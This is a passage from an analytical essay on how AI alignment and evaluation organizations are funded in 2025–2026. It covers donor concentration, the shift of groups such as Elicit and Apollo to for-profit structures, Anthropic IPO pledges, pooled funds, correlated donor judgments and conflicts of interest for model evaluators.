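Most alignment laboratories have no venue to rent out and would struggle to raise the amounts they need from small donations. MIRI's donors gave an average of about $5,150 each. At that average, the laboratory that has to replace $2.8 million a year would need about 540 donors, and it would have to find them without MIRI's long history or bestselling book. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned.

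### Investors and customers

A laboratory can also earn income by selling a product. Ought was a research nonprofit that studied *factored cognition*, the splitting of a hard question into small parts that separate people or AI systems can answer. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a $1.59 million grant from Open Philanthropy for this work. Ought also developed Elicit, a tool that uses language models to find research papers and extract information from them.

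In September 2023, Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose (Ought, 2023). Ought sold it the intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept an equity stake. To limit conflicts of interest, an independent board made the decision using an outside valuation. Elicit raised $9 million from investors, more than five times the 2020 grant, and had over 200,000 users a month at the time.

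Elicit's new customers also changed its priorities. By 2026 it had held more than 500 conversations with leading pharmaceutical companies and outside advisers about the future of research and development, and was testing its tool on systematic reviews of medical evidence. Elicit still describes its mission as improving reasoning, and better medical reviews are useful, but a drug company has no reason to pay for factored cognition as a way to align AI. Elicit's staff no longer needed Open Philanthropy to renew a grant, but they would have found it hard to return to their old agenda on this income.

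Theorem's customers want something closer to its original research. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that the company had four employees when it raised $6 million, in a round StartupIntros dates to January 2026. One customer had a 1,500-page specification and wanted its software to run 100 times faster without new errors. Theorem's system wrote 16,000 lines of code and checked them against a much shorter formal description. The customer used the code without reviewing it by hand.

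Theorem's founders want people to be able to check the work of highly capable AI programmers. Paying customers can help test this research idea because they suffer if the code is wrong. But Theorem's expansion into robotics, cryptocurrency and drug synthesis may draw it away from AI oversight.

Unlike grantmakers, investors generally cannot take their money back when a company changes its plans, so the first round works like a reserve. Investors are also likely to accept a pivot if they expect the new product to earn more. They have much less reason to accept one that would produce better alignment research but no revenue, and the company will need their goodwill, or that of other investors, when it next raises money.

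Luthien, a young nonprofit working on the safety of AI coding agents, decided to become a public benefit corporation in 2026 partly because a startup program it had joined required a for-profit structure. It also complained that grants moved more slowly than the market. Its founders hold shares with seven times the usual voting rights, so they can resist investors during the early rounds. Luthien's charter allows for a director to protect the mission, but the founders have postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. For now, its freedom to put research ahead of revenue depends mostly on the founders.

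### Government grants

A government can fund an agenda that another funder has rejected. A laboratory that Coefficient turns down can apply to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has its own expert staff who may judge the work differently. However, AI companies have paid for part of the project.

Government money usually pays for a specified piece of work, so it is more useful once a laboratory knows which new agenda it wants to pursue than while researchers are still looking for one. A contract can be even narrower and pay for expertise the organization already has. For example, METR earns a small part of its income by helping the European AI Office, which applies the EU's rules on advanced AI models, with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. A change of government or budget can also end public funding for reasons unrelated to the research,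 just as a donor's change of mind can end private funding.

### What studies of nonprofit revenue measure

In *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, Carroll and Stater (2009) examined US nonprofits' tax filings from 1991 to 2003. They found that revenue was less volatile in organizations that relied more equally on donations, earned income and investments, and more volatile in those that depended mainly on donations.

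Chikoto and Neely (2014), in *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity*, found that concentrating on fewer kinds of revenue helped US nonprofits grow. Hung and Hager (2019) combined 40 studies in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* and found that diversified organizations were in slightly better financial health. Both results can be true, since an organization that becomes very good at winning one kind of grant may expand quickly and then suffer badly when those grants end.

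*How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) found that only 144 of the more than 200,000 US nonprofits founded since 1970 had reached $50 million in yearly revenue. Most of the 144 had raised the bulk of their money from one type of funder, such as government. Foster and Fine selected organizations that had already succeeded, so their finding doesn't show how many others concentrated on one type of funder and failed.

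These studies provide little evidence about whether an organization could change its agenda, because they commonly measure diversification by type of revenue rather than by funder. They use a version of the concentration index applied earlier to the field's funders. Suppose one laboratory gets all its money from Good Ventures and another gets equal grants from 20 foundations. Both score 1 for concentration by type because all their income comes from donations. The first would also score 1 by funder, but the second would score 0.05. A third laboratory that gets half its income from one foundation and half from one AI company would score 0.5 by type and look fairly diversified, though losing either one could put it in serious trouble.

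A grantee can stay financially healthy by doing what its funder wants. If it drops every idea the funder dislikes, it may have steady revenue, growing reserves and excellent prospects of renewal, while a grantee that defends an unpopular agenda may lose money for several years and still turn out to be right. To measure freedom to change course, researchers would have to record what organizations wanted to work on, what they did instead, and what happened to their income when they changed direction.

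### Payment by the companies under assessment

The source of the money matters most for organizations that test AI companies' models. METR does not accept payment from those companies. Habryka said in 2024 that it had also mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. METR got its first large institutional funding through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organized by the conference nonprofit TED. PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, puts METR's share at about $17 million.

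The Audacious donors funded a particular plan, which METR set out in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR would develop ways to assess whether advanced AI systems can act as autonomous agents, and help companies and governments run the tests. This was already its main subject. METR has since also begun studying whether agents might take actions that nobody intended, and its funders now include several foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Why donate?*, METR argues that independent funding has been crucial for choosing the most promising research. Although METR makes this claim to raise money, it has enough funders that it could plausibly lose one and continue.

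METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it would accept donations from individual AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The lost donations matter because METR competes with the same companies for staff, and Barnes acknowledged that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree.

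METR's independence may reduce that of other organizations. Habryka argued that METR and the Alignment Research Center had left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy by absorbing a very large part of the money available from other funders. This effect is smaller when the money is new to the field. A reader who replied to Barnes thought the Audacious grant was especially valuable for this reason, since those donors would otherwise probably have spent the money on something less useful.

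METR still needs AI companies for access to their models, and it uses large amounts of free computing credits from them. A company could withdraw either without cutting any funding. Losing them would hurt an organization that evaluates the newest models far more than one that works on mathematical theory.

Open Philanthropy had supported Apollo Research with grants, including $2.18 million recorded in *Apollo Research — General Support*. Apollo also asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) argues that evaluators should earn such a price, as in established industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and accepts no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

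These rules prevent a company from openly buying a favorable result, but the company can still hire someone else next time. If one AI company supplied 70 percent of Apollo's income, the reserve formula would apply as it does to a foundation. Apollo would also have to guess which findings might lose it the next contract, and the company would have a direct commercial interest in those findings.

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could meet. Its investors include the grantmaker Macroscopic and the venture firm Fifty Years, which led the investment and had also led Elicit's round. Apollo is building tools that monitor AI coding agents and plans to sell them first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents, so it could end up evaluating some of its own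 customers.

Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. If the board grows to six, two seats will be reserved this way. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, though the other two directors could presumably outvote him on ordinary matters. Philanthropy will still pay for Apollo's governance work and some of its research, which makes sense for work that no customer would buy.

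Replacing Coefficient's grants with fees from AI companies would give an evaluator a new dominant funder with a stronger reason to dislike damaging results. The same fees would be less of a problem for a laboratory that sold an unrelated tool, or for an evaluator with many clients and enough savings to withstand losing any one of them. If an evaluator saved part of each fee until it had a year or two of costs in reserve, it could publish a damaging result about a company without needing that company's next contract to pay its staff.

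## Whether new donors and shared funds will reduce the concentration

New donors could make alignment laboratories less dependent on Good Ventures without requiring them to find customers or save for years. People in the field also expected this in 2022, when the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave large sums through their Future Fund. Grantees had a second major funder for most of that year, until the exchange collapsed in November and the fund collapsed with it.

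People kept applying for grants after the field's funding fell. Asya Bergal, who helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, reported that it received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 because the field had less money, and 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. One participant in a 2026 discussion recalled that many people had quit their jobs to start safety organizations while FTX was giving, and guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career sacrifices that made no sense without its money.

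A new donor who leaves suddenly can make a field more dependent on its dominant funder. Suppose the dominant funder supports ten laboratories, and a new donor supports ten more and then goes bankrupt. Twenty laboratories now need money from a funder that had been paying for ten, so each has more reason to propose what that funder likes.

Habryka has argued that Open Philanthropy also missed chances to bring in other donors. He had worked on the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, and his organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran Lightspeed Grants. According to Lightcone's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the application form took an hour or two, the program had about five evaluators, and Jaan Tallinn was the primary funder. Habryka wanted other donors to use the same system. Open Philanthropy gave him almost nothing for it, and he thought its staff considered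 the work a waste of time.

Another participant asked why Open Philanthropy should pay for a program that already had a rich donor. Habryka answered that he had wanted money for software and staff, not for grants. He conceded that Tallinn might have been the better person to ask. He also thought the discouragement had done more harm than the refusal.

Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more donors, and that Good Ventures' position as sole funder was an obstacle. He was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He was relying on Habryka's account of what the staff said, so his reply doesn't confirm it. But two years later he offered about $5 million to a new platform that Habryka had built for the same purpose, which suggests he meant what he wrote.

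### The 2026 figures

The digest of funders behind the 2025 table also estimates what each will give to AI safety in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 55.8% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 19.5% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13.9% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 1.7% |
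| All others listed | about 32 | about 63 | 3.5% |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,793 | 100% |

Coefficient's share falls from 72 percent to 56 percent and the concentration index from 0.54 to 0.37, slightly above the 0.33 that three equal funders would produce. The other funders together would give about five times as much as in 2025. To replace Coefficient's money, they would have to multiply their giving by 2.3, compared with 3.6 the year before. Almost all of the increase comes from Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

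These estimates are rough. In a spring recruitment post, Coefficient Giving said that its $1 billion would cover catastrophic biological risks as well as AI safety, but did not say how it would divide the money. If a fifth went to biological risks, Coefficient's share would be 50 percent and the index 0.33. But by September it expected spending on its AI work alone to pass $1 billion, which would make the original figures about right.

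The Longview estimate is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year. If Longview moved nothing in the second half, Coefficient's share would be 62 percent and the index would be 0.42. Some of the OpenAI Foundation's money will probably not go to AI safety, because the same program also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. With either correction, the field would still be less concentrated than it was in 2025.

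### What the Anthropic listing has released so far

The largest new source of money could be Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of shares that Anthropic and its people have set aside or pledged for public benefit. The values below use the closing price on November 23, $87.64.

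| Pool | Who gives | Value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, which put in 5 percent of its shares | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and match | About half the staff, with one to three company shares for each share pledged | about $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | The seven founders, who promised 80 percent of their shares | about $118 billion | Up to a year after the listing |

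Little of this money can have reached charities yet. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $28 billion at the later price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) says a cap limited these first sales to 10 percent of the group's restricted shares. Outsiders can't yet tell how many they sold. Restrictions on more shares lift on December 15, twice in January and on February 2. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

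The founders' promise is the least certain. Anthropic describes it in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Staff pledges may also take years to reach a laboratory, because many donors will use donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out a minimum each year.

No one has reserved these sums for AI safety either. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the Public Benefit Fund could support nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups, including workers affected by AI. Anthropic's other recent commitments include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area and $200 million for work on AI and jobs. An alignment laboratory would compete for funding with global health, animal welfare and local food banks.

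Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy also covers every cause. As Stan points out, it comes from a model and is not a commitment, and it depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic going public. Berger runs an organization that hopes to advise the new donors. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, made a similar estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

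Suppose 2 percent of Berger's $40 billion, or $800 million, went to AI safety. Coefficient's share of the 2026 total would fall to about 39 percent if the new donors made their own choices, but rise to about 69 percent if they all followed Coefficient's advice.

The second outcome is plausible because the field has few people who can assess grants. Coefficient says that it is now constrained mainly by people rather than money, and that each of its grantmakers handles at least $10 million a year on average. At that rate, $800 million would require about 80 more grantmakers, more than the estimated 30 to 60 now working full-time on AI safety. New donors who don't want to wait for an independent adviser will have to use existing advisers.

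### Funds with several donors

Shared funds give donors another way to avoid assessing grants themselves. On Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, each funder ranks the projects it wants to support, or the evaluators whose choices it wants to follow (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. A funder with $10 million and one with $5 million would pay $100,000 and $50,000 toward a $150,000 grant. Nobody can veto another funder's grant. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3 percent.

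Tentative commitments to Lightcone Commons' first round came to about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others put in as much, Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and the rest came from two anonymous donors, two funds and two individuals. These amounts give a concentration index of about 0.25, the same as for four equal funders. Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants, but it is too early to know whether they are supporting work that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

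The platform plans a round every three months. If each round distributes around $20 million, the total would be about $80 million a year, or 8 percent of what Coefficient expects to give. The platform also offers grantees less security than a three-year grant, because a funder can leave at any time before it confirms its final choices. After confirming, the funder has two months to pay, and Habryka will bar any funder that doesn't.

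EA Funds, which pools donations for several causes, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The new one started with about $1 million and was still seeking donors. It has a full-time head and expects most grants to be under $150,000. Grants of that size could help a researcher test an idea that has no track record, but the fund could not take over funding a laboratory from Coefficient. EA Funds has promised a first report on the new fund's grants by the end of 2026.

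The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised about $30 million from donors over three years. It has one full-time employee, so it probably adds only about one independent opinion on any given research agenda.

Longview Philanthropy advises individual donors and runs pooled funds. Its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes one of these funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund, whose donors leave the choice of grants to Longview's staff. The staff favor projects whose benefits they can explain to a wide range of donors. This probably makes fundraising easier, but it could exclude abstract or controversial agendas that other funders also find hard to support.

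A fund can also have more judges than donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used six recommenders in one round to advise two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Each recommender stated how much good another dollar would do for each applicant. An algorithm then went through the recommenders in turn, allocating money according to each one's answers, so an applicant that one recommender disliked could still get money on another's recommendation. This arrangement may help a laboratory with an unpopular agenda more than a fund with thousands of donors and one small team of grantmakers would.

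### How many independent judgments the new donors add

Donors who make the same mistakes protect an agenda less than their number suggests. Suppose *n* donors each estimate a project's value, their errors are equally large on average, and any two donors' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is then as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five donors and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

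| Donors | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

However many donors join, they can never provide the equivalent of more than 1/ρ independent judgments, where ρ is the correlation between their judgments. This limit is about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.6. Two donors with a correlation of only 0.1 provide about 1.8, more than 20 donors at 0.6. One new donor with different advisers and assumptions can therefore add more than many similar ones.

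Nobody has measured this correlation among alignment funders. Comparing their grants would overstate it, because two donors who support the same laboratory may both be right. The formula also applies to averaged opinions, but a laboratory may need only one willing funder. In the earlier three-funder example, which covered that case, a correlation of 0.5 removed half the benefit of the extra funders.

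Shared advice is one likely cause of correlated errors. In 2024, Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 outside donors. They turned down most of its recommendations, but they were still choosing from a list its staff had prepared, and an agenda the staff had underrated would probably not have been on it.

The shared funds also draw on the same small group of people. Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund and manages another fund that joined the first round of Lightcone Commons. He also evaluates grants for the platform and will advise the new Transformative AI Fund, whose head previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. Habryka hopes to recruit Cotra, formerly of Coefficient, and Redwood's chief scientist.

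However, several of the platform's confirmed evaluators disagree sharply with Coefficient, including Habryka and two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. These evaluators may make similar mistakes to one another, but they are less likely to share Coefficient's, which matters more to a laboratory that Coefficient has refused.

The platform has imported applications from other funders, which saves applicants time, and it encourages evaluators to share their assessments with one another and debate them. An evaluator who knows something important can correct the rest, but a mistaken first assessment could start an information cascade unless the others record their own opinions before reading it.

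### Fortunes that fall together

Funders with different opinions may still run out of money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI, and the wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff is mostly in Anthropic shares. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and according to AsiaOne, he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The nonprofit's name is not public, so it is unclear how much of Coefficient's future giving depends on those shares.

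Suppose four funders each provide a quarter of a laboratory's budget, and each has a 10 percent chance of stopping next year. If those chances are independent, the laboratory has a 0.01 percent chance of losing all four at once. If all four stop whenever AI shares crash, and only then, that chance is 10 percent. The laboratory's expected income is the same in both cases. Its concentration index is also 0.25 in both, because the index does not reflect where the funders' money comes from.

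Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.91 on the second. Canelakes calculates that the Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and company match together lost $12 billion of their estimated value between the first day and the following Monday.

A repeat of the FTX collapse is less likely, though. FTX had misused its customers' money, and its bankruptcy forced some grantees to return grants. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a fall in its share price is more likely to shrink donations than wipe them out. Donors can also protect their giving by selling shares early and holding the proceeds in a donor-advised fund. A fall in share prices caused by slower AI progress would also give alignment researchers more time, whereas one caused by high interest rates or trouble at a chipmaker would reduce their funding without giving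 them more time.

The greater danger may be that organizations grow before the money arrives. Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's programs from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected Good Ventures and others to give more in the future, though it warned that this later money was far from guaranteed. EA Funds argues for a similar increase in AI safety funding, so that enough organizations will exist to use the new money. EA Funds was raising money itself when it argued this, but new organizations do take time to build. If donors follow this advice and the new money doesn't arrive, many young organizations will need the same few established funders, as they did after 2022.

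### AI company staff as donors

Much of the new money would come from people who gain when AI companies do well, and some of it would pay for work meant to expose those companies' mistakes. One critic argued in 2026 that this could distort the field even if no one pressured a grantee. If most Anthropic staff would rather fund research their company can use than campaigns to stop it, the organizations doing that research will grow faster. Drug companies similarly distorted heart research by paying scientists whose methods already favored the companies. Another critic predicted that the money would go overwhelmingly to technical research and leave out political efforts to slow AI development.

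The first critic conceded that Anthropic's staff don't all agree and that some might fund the company's opponents. If half of its roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation program, more than 2,600 people could make separate decisions, a wider range of judges than Coefficient has. But the critic expected shared colleagues, information and advisers to produce enough agreement to shape the field. If the critic is right, money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40 percent of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than average. Slower growth could also have other causes, such as doubts about those groups' strategies.

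Anthropic itself has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. The donation shows that the company will fund some advocacy of regulation, but it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's donors would support rules that the company opposed.

The conflict of interest is not entirely new, because the laboratories' existing funder also had ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company years ago, and Karnofsky oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI grants while married to Anthropic's president. A donor who gives shares away also no longer profits if those shares rise, but Anthropic's founders would keep a fifth of theirs, worth about $30 billion at the November 23 price. Sataua explains that they could give away even 98 percent and still keep their say in how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

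How much the conflict matters depends on the work. Anthropic's staff want to know whether a method for detecting deception succeeds, and few outsiders can judge it as well. Accepting their money for that kind of research seems reasonably safe, though they may undervalue approaches that Anthropic could not use soon. The risk is greater for an organization that evaluates Anthropic's models or argues for limits on what it may build. METR has enough other supporters to refuse such donations. A smaller evaluator that needs them could ask for several years of unrestricted money at once, so that a critical report would not put its next payment at risk.
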